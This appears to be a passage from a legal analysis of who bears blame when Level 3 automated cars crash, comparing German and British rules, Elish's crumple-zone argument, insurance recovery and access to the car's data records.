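The same criticism applies to Germany's treatment of the missed roadworks, at least where the driver never saw the cones but a court decides that they were obvious. The driver is then legally at fault for missing something that the system was meant to notice and also missed. The Bundesrat had made a similar complaint about the 2017 bill. The criticism is much less persuasive if the driver did see the cones, since braking would have been easy.

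Elish's argument does not fit the British rules as well. The user is immune for the crash at six seconds and for the missed roadworks, and the regulator can act against the authorised self-driving entity. In effect, the user becomes Elish's crumple zone only when the transition period ends. How fair that is depends on whether the period gives an ordinary person enough time to get ready.

One reply from defenders of the rules is that control at the moment of impact is the wrong test. The sleeping driver could do nothing at 14 seconds, but could have stopped for a rest half an hour earlier. For this reason, the law already blames people who fall asleep while driving ordinary cars. The reply is sound, though weaker at Level 3, because monotonous automated driving itself makes people sleepy. The manufacturer should therefore share responsibility for detecting sleep in time.

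Another reply is that Level 3 depends on someone being ready to take over. If missing a takeover demand had no consequences, more people would sleep and more cars would stop in live lanes. But the threat of prosecution can only influence choices the driver makes beforehand, such as whether to travel when tired, and cannot improve a startled driver's steering. A modest penalty for sleeping, whether or not anyone was hurt, would deter it more directly than a serious charge against the few drivers whose stopped cars happen to be hit.

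Defenders can also point out that blame and payment are separate. In all four crashes an insurer pays the victim, and in two it may recover the money from the manufacturer. This answers part of the criticism, but the insurer's payment does little for a driver left with a criminal record. The German driver who is hurt when the system fails may also have no insurer to claim from.

The available evidence may also make it easier to blame the driver. The DSSAD distinguishes four ways a driver can switch the system off, but records nothing about what the system detected or why it took the path it did. A prosecutor can therefore establish within days what the driver did, while the manufacturer is likely to hold any record of what the sensors detected. The new EU directive's disclosure rules should help in civil claims, but they do not apply to criminal trials, where a driver may need the same data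 to show that the car was at fault.
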